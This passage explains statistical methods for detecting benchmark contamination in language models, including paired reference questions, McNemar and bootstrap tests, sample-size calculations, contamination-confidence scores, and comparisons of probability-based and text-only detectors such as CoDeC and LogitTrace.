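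LogProber keeps a running total of the log-probabilities of the question's tokens. If the model has memorised the text, the tokens after the first few words have probabilities near 1, so the total levels off. In the paper's illustration, this happens with the opening line of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, while the total for a reworded version keeps changing. LogProber converts the shape of this curve into a score, and values below 1 indicate likely contamination.

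In a test with Llama 1 7B, the average score was −0.40 for seven well-known trick questions, including the one about a bat and a ball that cost £1.10 together, and 2.64 for seven new questions with the same structure. After the model was trained on the new questions and their answers, the average for those questions fell to −0.83.

LogProber can miss a memorised answer, however. Developers often fine-tune chat models by training them to predict only the reply, with the question supplied as context. When Yax and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned the answers but not the wording of the questions, and LogProber found nothing. Scores for the question and the answer therefore complement each other:

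| | Answer looks memorised | Answer does not look memorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Question looks familiar** | The model trained on both, or it saw only the question and is confident for another reason | The model probably saw the question without its answer |
| **Question does not look familiar** | The model trained only on the answer, or it is simply confident | No sign of exposure |

Paraphrasing makes the bottom row harder to interpret, because a model trained on a reworded question and its answer could also assign a low probability to the original wording and still produce the answer.

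The reference set controls for confidence that doesn't come from memory. For example, a reference version of the sequence puzzle might be 24524524524524524. The model would continue it with a 5 just as confidently, so the pair would add nothing to the gap. The comparison also cancels out general arithmetic skill and a habit of giving confident answers, as long as they affect both sets equally.

Comparing GSM8K with GSM1K can't cancel out anything that affects only one set. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists several explanations for a gap between them. The model may have memorised GSM8K, but the sets may also be imperfectly matched, GSM1K may be harder in a way that nobody controlled for, or the model may have adapted to GSM8K's style of writing. Using probabilities instead of text doesn't rule out any of these. It may even make small mismatches in length, first digits or formatting easier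 to mistake for memorisation, because probabilities respond to differences that would rarely change a written answer.

*Excess Separability* recommends checking how well superficial features alone distinguish the benchmark set from the reference set before testing the model. For the probability metrics, an auditor could train a simple classifier on each answer's token count, first digit and formatting. If the sets are of equal size and the classifier's accuracy is clearly above 50%, the auditor needs to fix the reference set before interpreting a gap in the metrics.

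## Testing the gap and choosing the sample size

If a model gets 42% of the benchmark questions and 34% of the reference questions right, the 8-point gap may come from memorised answers or from luck in which questions were chosen. The auditor has to work out how often luck alone would produce a gap this large, and how many questions it takes to tell luck from memorisation.

### Why probabilities usually need fewer questions

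A model's score on a question varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and a model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Let $x$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The variance of the score, which is the average squared distance from its mean, is then

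$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[x(1-x)]$$

The first term comes from differences between questions, and the second from randomness within each question. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of $x$ is then 1/2 and the average of $x^2$ is 1/3, so

$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}, \qquad \text{E}[x(1-x)] = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{6}$$

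Grading one sampled answer per question gives a total variance of 1/4, while reading the probability of the correct answer, $x$, directly reduces it to 1/12. An auditor who reads $x$ therefore gets the same precision from 100 questions as from 300 graded answers. First-token probability and length-normalised answer probability aren't exactly $x$, but they don't involve a random draw either.

Using probabilities reduces the number of questions needed even further when the auditor compares matched pairs. A benchmark question that is hard for the model will probably have a hard reference version too, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two values of $x$, the differences between questions contribute 1/12 to the variance of the gap. (Miller gives 1/9, but the formula works out to 1/12.) Sampling adds another 1/6 for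 each of the two answers, which subtraction doesn't cancel. The total variance is 5/12 with sampled answers and 1/12 with probabilities, so the auditor needs a fifth as many questions when using probabilities.

Real questions are not spread so evenly, but measurements support the same conclusion. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between repeated answers to the same question usually exceeded the variation between questions that remained after pairing. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, the smallest significant difference was typically 11 percentage points without pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many answers averaged per task. Pairing could help less in a memorisation audit, which pairs two versions of a question instead of two models, because the versions may differ in difficulty.

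In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting values. For each benchmark, they divided the average score by the standard deviation across the ten copies. This ratio was higher for probability-based scores than for accuracy on all ten benchmarks where they compared the two. On GSM8K, it was 15.2 for the probability-based score and 7.9 for accuracy.

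A steady score can still be insensitive. On MMLU, the ratio for the probability-based score was 348, although the models did little better than guessing. An auditor needs a metric that changes when benchmark answers have leaked and otherwise stays steady.

The saving also depends on the size of the gap in each metric. For Qwen2.5-Math on the reworded GSM8K questions, the gap was 0.091 in accuracy but only 0.044 in first-token probability. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, which can cancel most of the saving.

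### Why greedy decoding does not give the same benefit

Greedy decoding also removes the random draw and needs no access to probabilities, but it doesn't offer the same saving. Miller shows why with a true-or-false test. Under greedy decoding, a model always answers a question correctly if it gives the correct answer a probability above 1/2, and wrongly otherwise. Values of $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 therefore become scores of 1 on half the questions and 0 on the other half.

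| What the auditor records | Variance between questions | Variance within questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| One greedy answer | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |

Greedy decoding shifts the noise from randomness within questions to differences between them. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a code reasoning benchmark. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from randomness within questions, while at 0.2 most came from differences between them, but the total was about the same.

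Rounding can also shift the average. If $x$ is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its mean is 2/3, but greedy decoding gives an average score of 3/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Greedy decoding is still the safer choice for detecting recall. It gives the same score on every run, but that score may be imprecise because a new set of questions could change it.

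An auditor without probabilities can reduce the noise by sampling several answers to each question and averaging them. With $K$ answers per question and the same assumptions as before, the variance of the paired gap is

$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{3K}$$

Sampling four answers per question instead of one cuts the number of questions needed by 60%, and sampling ten cuts it by 72%. The limit is 80%, which is the reduction that reading the token probabilities would achieve. The auditor has to average the answers to each question before running a test, because treating them as separate questions would make the result look more certain than it is.

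### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores

Accuracy and consistency give each question a score of 0 or 1. To test the gap, Lan and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs where the model scores 1 on one version and 0 on the other. Statisticians call these discordant pairs. Suppose an audit of 500 pairs gives these counts:

| | Reference question right | Reference question wrong |
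|---|---|---|
| **Original question right** | 125 | 85 |
| **Original question wrong** | 45 | 245 |

The model gets 210 originals and 170 reference questions right, or 42% and 34%. The 370 pairs with the same result on both versions contribute nothing to the gap. If memorisation made no difference and the versions were equally hard, each of the 130 discordant pairs would be as likely to favour the original as the reference, like a coin toss. With $b$ pairs right only on the original and $c$ right only on the reference, the test statistic is

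$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{85 - 45}{\sqrt{130}} \approx 3.5$$

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. A one-sided test counts only results in the suspected direction, here a higher score on the benchmark. For a $z$ of 3.5, the one-sided p-value is about 0.0002. If an auditor ignored the pairing and treated 42% and 34% as scores on unrelated questions, $z$ would be only 2.6 and the p-value about 0.005.

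With the same proportions in 100 pairs, the model answers only the original correctly in 17 pairs and only the reference correctly in 9. The gap is still 8 points, but $z$ falls to 8/√26, or about 1.6, and the p-value rises to about 0.06, which most auditors would not call significant.

With so few discordant pairs, the choice of formula affects the result. The $z$ formula approximates the coin-toss probabilities by a normal curve. An exact version adds up the probabilities of 17 or more heads in 26 tosses and gives 0.084. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of exactly 17 heads and gives 0.061. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions and concluded that this exact one is too cautious and that the mid-p and normal versions are better. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares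 text classifiers, uses the $z$ formula in squared form and switches to mid-p below 20 discordant pairs. An auditor could adopt the same rule.

Every version of the test has little power on very small benchmarks. If all discordant pairs favour the original, five pairs give an exact p-value of 1/32, or 0.03, while four give 0.06. To get below 0.05 on a contest with 15 problems, the model would therefore have to solve at least a third of the originals and fail their reference versions.

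### The bootstrap for probabilities

Probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so counting discordant pairs would waste information. For these metrics Lan and colleagues use a bootstrap test, which estimates the effect of luck by redrawing the auditor's own data many times. A paired version works as follows:

1. For each pair, subtract the probability for the reference answer from the probability for the original answer.
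2. Draw as many pairs as the audit contains, at random and with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences in this new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (Lan and colleagues use 10,000 draws).
5. Take the share of averages that are zero or below as the one-sided p-value.

Suppose five pairs have differences of 0.30, 0.25, 0.05, 0.00 and −0.10, which average 0.10. One draw might include the first pair twice and leave out the second, which gives 0.30, 0.30, 0.05, 0.00 and −0.10, with an average of 0.11. Another might include the last pair three times and have a negative average. If 120 of 10,000 draws have an average of zero or below, the p-value is 0.012.

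The bootstrap can't show how much a question outside the sample might have changed the result, which is a problem when the sample is small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. Bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals were too narrow, including in paired comparisons. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks.

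Their simulations used right-or-wrong scores, so the bootstrap may do better with probabilities, which vary more smoothly. An auditor with 50 to 100 questions should still treat a borderline bootstrap result as weaker than its p-value suggests. With several hundred questions the problem largely goes away, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over large benchmarks.

All these tests assume that the pairs are independent. This assumption fails if several questions share a passage, or if the auditor writes three reference versions of one question and counts them as three pairs. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, tripled after correcting for shared passages. The auditor can average the scores of a question's reference versions to keep one pair per benchmark question. If questions share passages, the auditor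 can redraw whole passages in the bootstrap instead of single pairs.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size. By convention researchers aim for 80%. For McNemar's test, let $g$ be the true gap and $d$ the share of discordant pairs. The number of pairs needed is about

$$N = \frac{\left(z_\alpha \sqrt{d} + z_\beta \sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

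A one-sided test at the 5% level has $z_\alpha = 1.645$, and 80% power has $z_\beta = 0.842$. In the example above, $g$ is 0.08 and $d$ is 130/500, or 0.26, so

$$N = \frac{(1.645 \times 0.510 + 0.842 \times 0.504)^2}{0.0064} \approx 250$$

With 100 pairs, the test would miss an 8-point gap slightly more than half the time. Medical researchers use a two-sided form of this formula to compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

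The table shows how quickly the number of pairs grows as the gap shrinks.

| True gap | Pairs needed if 20% are discordant | Pairs needed if 26% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | 160 |
| 8 points | 190 | 250 |
| 5 points | 490 | 640 |
| 3 points | 1,370 | 1,780 |

The auditor doesn't know the share of discordant pairs in advance but can estimate it from a similar model. The free program G*Power does the same calculation. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that the program requires the share of discordant pairs and an odds ratio. In this example, the odds ratio is 85/45, or about 1.9.

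The auditor should fix the number of questions before looking at the results. If the auditor keeps adding questions until the p-value drops below 0.05, each new check is another chance of a false alarm. Running many tests has the same effect. If an auditor runs ten independent tests on clean data, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 40%.

### From a p-value to contamination confidence

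A p-value of 0.01 means that a clean model would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed 1% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is clean, and it doesn't account for how likely the result would be if the model had memorised answers. A Bayes factor compares the two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the observed data under one by their probability under the other.

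Lan and colleagues convert the p-value into a limit on the Bayes factor. If there is no real difference, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their probability density is 1 everywhere. If the model has memorised answers, small p-values are more common. A simple family of curves with this shape is

$$f(p) = a\,p^{a-1}, \qquad 0 < a \le 1$$

A smaller $a$ puts more of the probability near zero. Nobody knows the right value of $a$, so the calculation uses the one most favourable to memorisation. The logarithm of $f$ is $\ln a + (a-1)\ln p$, which is largest when $1/a + \ln p = 0$, or $a = -1/\ln p$. Since $p^{-1/\ln p} = 1/e$, putting this value back into $f$ gives

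$$\text{BF} = \frac{1}{-e\,p \ln p}$$

The condition $a \le 1$ holds only for p-values up to $1/e$ (about 0.37). For larger p-values the flat curve is the best choice, so BF is 1. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, recommend this bound to researchers who have a p-value but cannot calculate a full Bayes factor. They explain that the bound also holds under more general assumptions than this family of curves.

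To get from a Bayes factor to a probability, the auditor multiplies it by the prior odds, which are the odds of contamination before the test. Lan and colleagues set these at even. The odds after the test are then BF to 1, and contamination confidence is

$$C = \frac{\text{BF}}{\text{BF} + 1}$$

| One-sided p-value | Bayes factor bound | Contamination confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 or more | 1 | 0.50 |
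| 0.05 | 2.46 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 7.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 53.3 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 399 | 0.998 |

A result that just reaches the usual 5% level therefore has a contamination confidence of 0.71. A confidence of 0.95 requires a p-value of about 0.0034. With an 8-point gap and 26% discordant pairs, an 80% chance of reaching that p-value requires about 510 pairs, compared with 250 for the 5% level.

### Reading the score

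Contamination confidence is an upper bound on the probability that the gap is real. It uses the curve most favourable to memorisation, so a full calculation would normally give a lower number. Bayarri and colleagues warn that the bound can be far too high when a test has little power. In one deliberately extreme example, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an upper bound of 399 on the Bayes factor, while the true value is 1.9. The bound may also fail for one-sided tests, which Lan and colleagues use, although Bayarri and colleagues describe such failures as minor.

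The assumption of even prior odds may also be wrong. With a p-value of 0.001, an auditor who thought beforehand that the chance of contamination was 10% would get a score of at most 0.86, not 0.98. A score near 1 means only that the gap is probably real. If the reference questions are harder than the originals, a clean model will also reach a high score once the audit has enough questions.

The score depends heavily on the number of questions, so it is a poor measure of how severe the contamination is, although Lan and colleagues present it as a measure of both severity and likelihood. In the worked example, the 8-point gap gives a score of 0.995 with 500 pairs and 0.69 with 100. The gap and its margin of error are more informative about the amount memorised. The 95% interval for the gap is about 4 to 12 points with 500 pairs and about −2 to 18 with 100.

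The bootstrap limits how high the score can go. With 10,000 draws, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.0001, which corresponds to a score of 0.998. If no draw has an average of zero or below, Lan and colleagues report the score as above 0.998. McNemar's test has no such limit, so accuracy can score 1.000. The higher number does not make the evidence from accuracy stronger than a probability metric's "above 0.998".

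A score of 0.5 does not show that a model is clean. The formula cannot give a lower value, so even perfect data from a clean model would not count as evidence against contamination. A contaminated model can also score 0.5 by chance, which happens about a fifth of the time if the true gap is 8 points and the audit has only 50 pairs.

### An experiment with 50 to 1,000 questions

To see how many questions each metric needs in practice, Lan and colleagues reused the Qwen2.5-Math model they had fine-tuned on paraphrases of half of Omni-MATH. They tested it on 50 to 1,000 of the original questions from that half. The model had trained on reworded versions of these questions, so a good metric should give a score near 1. The table shows the gap between the benchmark and the reference set, followed by the contamination confidence.

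| Questions | Accuracy | Consistency | First-token probability | Length-normalised answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 points, 0.578 | 2.0 points, 0.500 | 0.170, 0.951 | 0.110, 0.867 |
| 100 | 10.0 points, 0.794 | 2.0 points, 0.500 | 0.129, 0.946 | 0.124, 0.997 |
| 200 | 7.5 points, 0.888 | 5.5 points, 0.632 | 0.093, 0.973 | 0.099, above 0.998 |
| 500 | 8.2 points, 0.999 | 2.8 points, 0.590 | 0.116, above 0.998 | 0.089, above 0.998 |
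| 1,000 | 10.0 points, 1.000 | 4.9 points, 0.986 | 0.131, above 0.998 | 0.096, above 0.998 |

Lan and colleagues sort the metrics into three tiers:

| Metric | Access needed | Stability | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both probability metrics | Token probabilities and correct answers | High | 50 to 100 |
| Accuracy | Generated text and correct answers | Medium | 200 to 500 |
| Consistency | Generated text only | Lower | About 1,000 |

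On this model, an auditor without token probabilities therefore needed roughly four or five times as many questions. A benchmark with thousands of questions has enough for this, but one with 50 does not.

The first row doesn't fully support the top tier. Lan and colleagues write that both probability metrics score above 0.94 with as few as 50 to 100 questions, but length-normalised answer probability scored only 0.867 with 50. First-token probability scored above 0.94 with 50, although Bowyer and colleagues found the bootstrap unreliable at sample sizes in this range.

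In the accuracy column, the gap is 10 points at both 50 and 100 questions, so the rise in the score from 0.578 to 0.794 shows the effect of sample size alone. Both scores match the results the exact McNemar test would give for 9 pairs against 4 and 16 against 6. The mid-p version would have given about 0.63 and 0.84 for the same counts. Part of accuracy's disadvantage in small samples may therefore come from the exact test being conservative.

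Consistency changes less regularly with sample size. Its score falls from 0.632 at 200 questions to 0.590 at 500 because the gap shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.8. Lan and colleagues report one result per size, so the table can't show how much the results would vary with a different random selection of questions. The boundaries between the tiers are rough for the same reason.

The length-normalised answer probabilities in this experiment are much higher than in the paper's main table. If predictable formatting tokens raised them, those tokens may also have narrowed the gap and lowered the score at 50 questions.

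The experiment used a heavily contaminated model. Lan and colleagues trained it on six paraphrases of every question in that half of the benchmark, then continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. If only a tenth of the benchmark had leaked, a 10-point gap in accuracy would shrink to about 1 point. If 26% of pairs were discordant, detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 16,000 pairs, more than three times the number of questions in Omni-MATH.

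## How the metrics compare when the training data are known

The experiment with 50 to 1,000 questions covered one heavily contaminated model. Researchers need more models with known training data to find out whether probabilities detect contamination better in general. They can plant benchmark questions in the training data themselves or use models whose developers have published what they trained on.

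### Planted questions in small models

Sela fine-tuned Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on text that contained benchmark questions and answers. For GSM8K, the text combined 300 ordinary examples with 0, 1, 5 or 10 copies of 100 planted ones. Sela held out another 100 examples, then measured how accurately each detector distinguished the planted examples from the held-out ones. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. Sela did the same with MATH and, on a smaller scale, with HumanEval.

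Sela also varied the amount of training. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, while LoRA adds a small number of new weights and trains only those. Sela used a small LoRA and a large one. For the biggest model, the small LoRA trained about 0.2% as many weights as full fine-tuning, and the large one about 6%. Sela trained all the models for three passes through the text, and repeated the training with 20 passes for GSM8K. The combinations add up to 144 conditions.

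Sela tested three detectors. CDD uses only the model's output and looks for near-identical sampled replies. The other two are logit-based and use the perplexity and the Min-K% score of the question. For the largest model, the paper lists 27 conditions with planted questions and three passes. If any accuracy above 0.55 counts as better than chance, CDD beat chance in 7 of them, perplexity in 26 and Min-K% in 25. The table shows the nine GSM8K conditions.

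| Training | Copies | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LoRA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Small LoRA | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Small LoRA | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Large LoRA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Large LoRA | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large LoRA | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
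| Full fine-tuning | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cut-off of 0.55 is easy to pass, because Sela chose each detector's threshold on the same examples that measured its accuracy. With 100 planted and 100 held-out examples, a detector giving random scores would exceed 0.55 about 30% of the time. With HumanEval's 32 of each, it would do so about 60% of the time. CDD benefits little from this, since most of its scores are exactly zero. At a stricter cut-off of 0.70, the logit-based detectors still do much better than CDD. Perplexity succeeds in 17 conditions and Min-K% in 19, compared with 5 for CDD.

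One of Sela's examples shows why CDD fails. In the question, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more. After training on ten copies with the small LoRA, the model had learned GSM8K's style of step-by-step arithmetic, but a sampled solution still differed in content from the greedy one, so CDD detected nothing. After full fine-tuning, the two solutions were the same. Perplexity can detect the earlier stage too, because the question becomes more predictable well before the model produces the same reply each time.

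More training can produce the repetition that CDD relies on. With the small LoRA and ten copies, going from 3 passes to 20 raised CDD's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.51 to 0.92. Accuracy also rose with model size. With the large LoRA, 20 passes and ten copies, it was 0.64 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.93 for the largest. CDD might therefore do better on today's much larger models. Dong and colleagues originally tested it on models with about 7 billion parameters.

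Sela's result also provides little evidence about memorised answers. Sela applied perplexity and Min-K% to the questions, so high detection accuracy shows that the model recognised their wording. CDD is only one way to use generated text, and Sela did not test the simplest alternative, which is to compare the model's accuracy on the benchmark with its accuracy on new questions.

### The four zero-reasoning metrics

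Lan and colleagues compared the metrics on Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, which had both trained on the GSM8K and MATH questions. They used 500 questions from GSM8K and 700 from MATH, in the original wording and in paraphrase. They also tested two Olmo models on the MATH questions, which are in those models' training data too.

GSM1K and the half of Omni-MATH held out from Qwen2.5-Math's fine-tuning served as clean controls. Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on paraphrases of half of a mixed set of physics, chemistry, business and finance questions, and the other half was used as a control.

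The table gives the contamination confidence for each metric, with "above 0.998" as the highest possible entry for a probability metric.

| Model | Questions | In training data | Accuracy | Consistency | First token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | Yes | 0.993 | 0.998 | above 0.998 | above 0.998 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K, paraphrased | Original wording | 0.917 | 0.879 | above 0.998 | above 0.998 |
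| DeepSeek-Math | MATH, paraphrased | Original wording | 1.000 | 0.993 | above 0.998 | above 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 | above 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K, paraphrased | Original wording | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.936 | above 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH, paraphrased | Original wording | 1.000 | 1.000 | above 0.998 | above 0.998 |
| Olmo 2 7B | MATH | Yes | 0.879 | 0.891 | 0.995 | above 0.998 |
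| Olmo 3 7B | MATH | Yes | 0.992 | 0.977 | above 0.998 | above 0.998 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K | No | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K | No | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.533 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math | Omni-MATH, held-out half | No | 0.551 | 0.638 | 0.618 | 0.591 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Mixed subjects, held-out half | No | 0.567 | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.605 |

Token probabilities outperform text-only metrics most clearly on Olmo 2. The model got 100 of the 700 MATH questions right, against 70 of the reference questions. Accuracy therefore scores 0.879, while whole-answer probability scores above 0.998. The gap in whole-answer probability is no larger (0.113 against 0.082), so its higher score probably comes from lower noise.

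First-token probability scored lower than accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math, with 0.964 against 1.000 on the original GSM8K questions and 0.936 against 0.996 on the paraphrases. This may be partly because it gives credit for a correct first digit. It also scored lower than accuracy, with 0.954 against 0.987, on the Qwen3-8B model that had trained on both paraphrased and renumbered questions. Whole-answer probability scored above 0.998 on every contaminated pair in the table, including this one.

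The metrics differ less in practice than in their scores. The lowest score for a contaminated pair, 0.879, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would have detected all eight contaminated pairs with any of the four metrics, including the two that need only text. However, these tests used 500 to 700 questions, and the probability metrics would have an advantage on smaller benchmarks.

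None of the four clean pairs would have caused a false alarm at that level. The held-out halves are the more convincing controls, because they come from the same benchmarks as the contaminated halves and Lan and colleagues made the reference questions for both in the same way. But four pairs are too few to establish the test's false-alarm rate. Even if they were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 50%.

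### A text-only test that beats several probability scores

In Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, the best evidence against a general advantage for probabilities comes from a test that never asks the model to solve a question. It checks whether the model's next-token prediction changes when the auditor places related text in front. For each text in a dataset, the auditor:

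1. finds the three most similar other texts in the dataset and takes 100 tokens from each as context
2. chooses up to 16 positions where the words just before the next token also appear in that context
3. gives the model the true text up to each position and asks for the next token, once without the context and once with it
4. counts a position as "helped" if the context turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and as "hurt" if it does the opposite.

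Positions where the prediction stays right or stays wrong don't count. The contamination score is the share of the changes that were for the worse:

$$S = \frac{\text{hurt}}{\text{helped} + \text{hurt}}$$

Adding other patents as context can help the model complete a patent it has never seen, but can hurt when it has memorised the patent. For example, if the model has never seen a patent that contains "radio frequency signal", it might continue "radio frequency" with "identification" when it has no context, but it can copy "signal" if the added patents use the full phrase. If the model has memorised a different patent well enough to continue "a voltage with high" with "precision", it may switch to "frequency" when the added patents mention "a voltage with high frequency".

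When a dataset is unfamiliar, a model can pick up its vocabulary and format from context drawn from it. If the model was trained on the dataset, it has already learned these, and the extra text can interfere with what it memorised. With Pythia 410M, for example, context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11 in a patent from the training data, which gives a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, context helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, which gives a score of 0.09.

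Some of this difference arises because context can hurt only where the model was already right, and models are right more often on text they have seen. Lau and colleagues therefore checked whether the test provides information beyond plain next-token accuracy, which they measured at positions chosen in the same way and with the same number of requests.

The comparison covered 11 base models whose training data are public. The seen datasets were parts of that data, such as Wikipedia and court opinions, and most of the unseen ones were newer, such as news and patents from 2025. The context test separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.952, and next-token accuracy did so with an AUC of 0.791. Both did better than two scores that need token probabilities, loss (0.585) and Min-K% (0.599).

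The closest logit-based equivalent is CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced before the text-only version. CoDeC measures the average log-probability of each text with and without another text from the same dataset in front. If $\Delta(x_i)$ is the change that the added text causes, the score for $N$ texts is the share whose log-probability falls:

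$$S_{\text{CoDeC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

CoDeC had an AUC of 0.961 in Lau and colleagues' tests, barely above that of the text-only version. Both methods use each text as its own control. Loss and Min-K% have no control, so they do not distinguish text that the model has seen from text that is easy to predict. In this experiment, having a good control improved detection far more than having access to token probabilities.

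The text-only test also raised few false alarms. Lau and colleagues set the threshold for each model using only the other models' results, aiming to flag at most 5% of unseen datasets. The text-only test then found 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. CoDeC found 110 with the same number of false alarms, while loss found 21 and Min-K% found 16. Six of the text-only test's nine false alarms were on the same dataset, the patents from 2025.

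The test doesn't require probabilities, but an auditor must be able to make the model continue the supplied text, which on a chat model means using prefill. With prefill, the most likely token was the true next token at 73% of positions. When Lau and colleagues put the text in the user's message instead, this fell to under 2%, because the model replied to the text rather than continuing it.

### Separating exposure from date and topic

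The seen and unseen datasets differ in age and subject, so a detector could score well by detecting those differences. To see how easy this would be, Lau and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the texts' words and letter sequences, without using any language model. It reached an AUC of 0.718, higher than loss or Min-K%, but it identified none of the seen datasets at a threshold that allows 5% false alarms.

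Lau and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates the explanations more directly. They fine-tuned Pythia 410M on neither, one or both of GSM8K and MBPP, which a text classifier can tell apart perfectly.

| Fine-tuned on | Score for GSM8K | Score for MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The score changed with exposure, even though the difference between the two datasets was the same in every row. This is strong evidence that the test can detect exposure, but it comes from a small model fine-tuned for four passes.

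Lau and colleagues also assigned exposure at random. They divided 16 datasets newer than the models' original training data into seen and unseen groups in four random ways, then fine-tuned 14 models for one pass on each seen group. The table compares the resulting AUCs with those from the models' original training data. For next-token accuracy, the auditor reads the first 32 positions of each text.

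| Method | Needs probabilities | Original training data | Random exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context test | No | 0.952 | 0.858 |
| Next-token accuracy | No | 0.674 | 0.935 |
| Loss | Yes | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Min-K% | Yes | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| CoDeC | Yes | 0.961 | 0.951 |

With random exposure, the context test does worse than Min-K% and even plain next-token accuracy. Fine-tuning on a few datasets leaves a much stronger trace than including one dataset among many in pretraining, so detection is easier here for loss, Min-K% and accuracy. The context test's lead in the first column may also be partly due to date and topic. CoDeC is the only method in the table that does well in both settings, so probabilities still have some advantage when the comparison is equally good.

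Neither context method shows that a model memorised a particular answer. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on part of MMLU, CoDeC also gave a high score to MMLU questions that the model had not seen. They also tracked Olmo 7B during its original training, and the scores for its training datasets rose sharply within about the first 2% of training, then stayed nearly level. The model had probably not seen most of the texts in those datasets by then, so it must have become familiar with the kind of text rather than with each item. Zawalski and colleagues therefore warn that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data.

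Results for single texts support the same conclusion. When Lau and colleagues scored each document separately, the AUC of the context test fell from 0.952 to 0.780, and CoDeC's fell from 0.961 to 0.856. An auditor could use either method to learn whether a model is familiar with a benchmark, but would need a zero-reasoning test to learn whether the model can recall the answers.

### When the questions are reworded

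*LogitTrace* compares detectors on the harder task of classifying single questions after rewording. Its contaminated items are problems from AIME and MATH-500 that a model could complete word for word from a partial statement. The clean items come from newer mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o mini then paraphrased both groups.

The paper's own detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it works only on open-weight models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the detector converts the state after each layer into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9. A small neural network then classifies the pattern of these probabilities across layers. The idea is that a model settles on an answer in earlier layers when it remembers the answer than when it has to work it out.

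The table shows results on the paraphrased items. Each cell lists the percentage of contaminated items the detector flagged, followed by the percentage of clean items it wrongly flagged. Output similarity is a text-only method based on CDD.

| Model | Perplexity | Output similarity | LogitTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2 / 0.4 | 62.6 / 45.3 | 63.1 / 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 / 3.7 | 50.5 / 20.9 | 56.2 / 2.6 |
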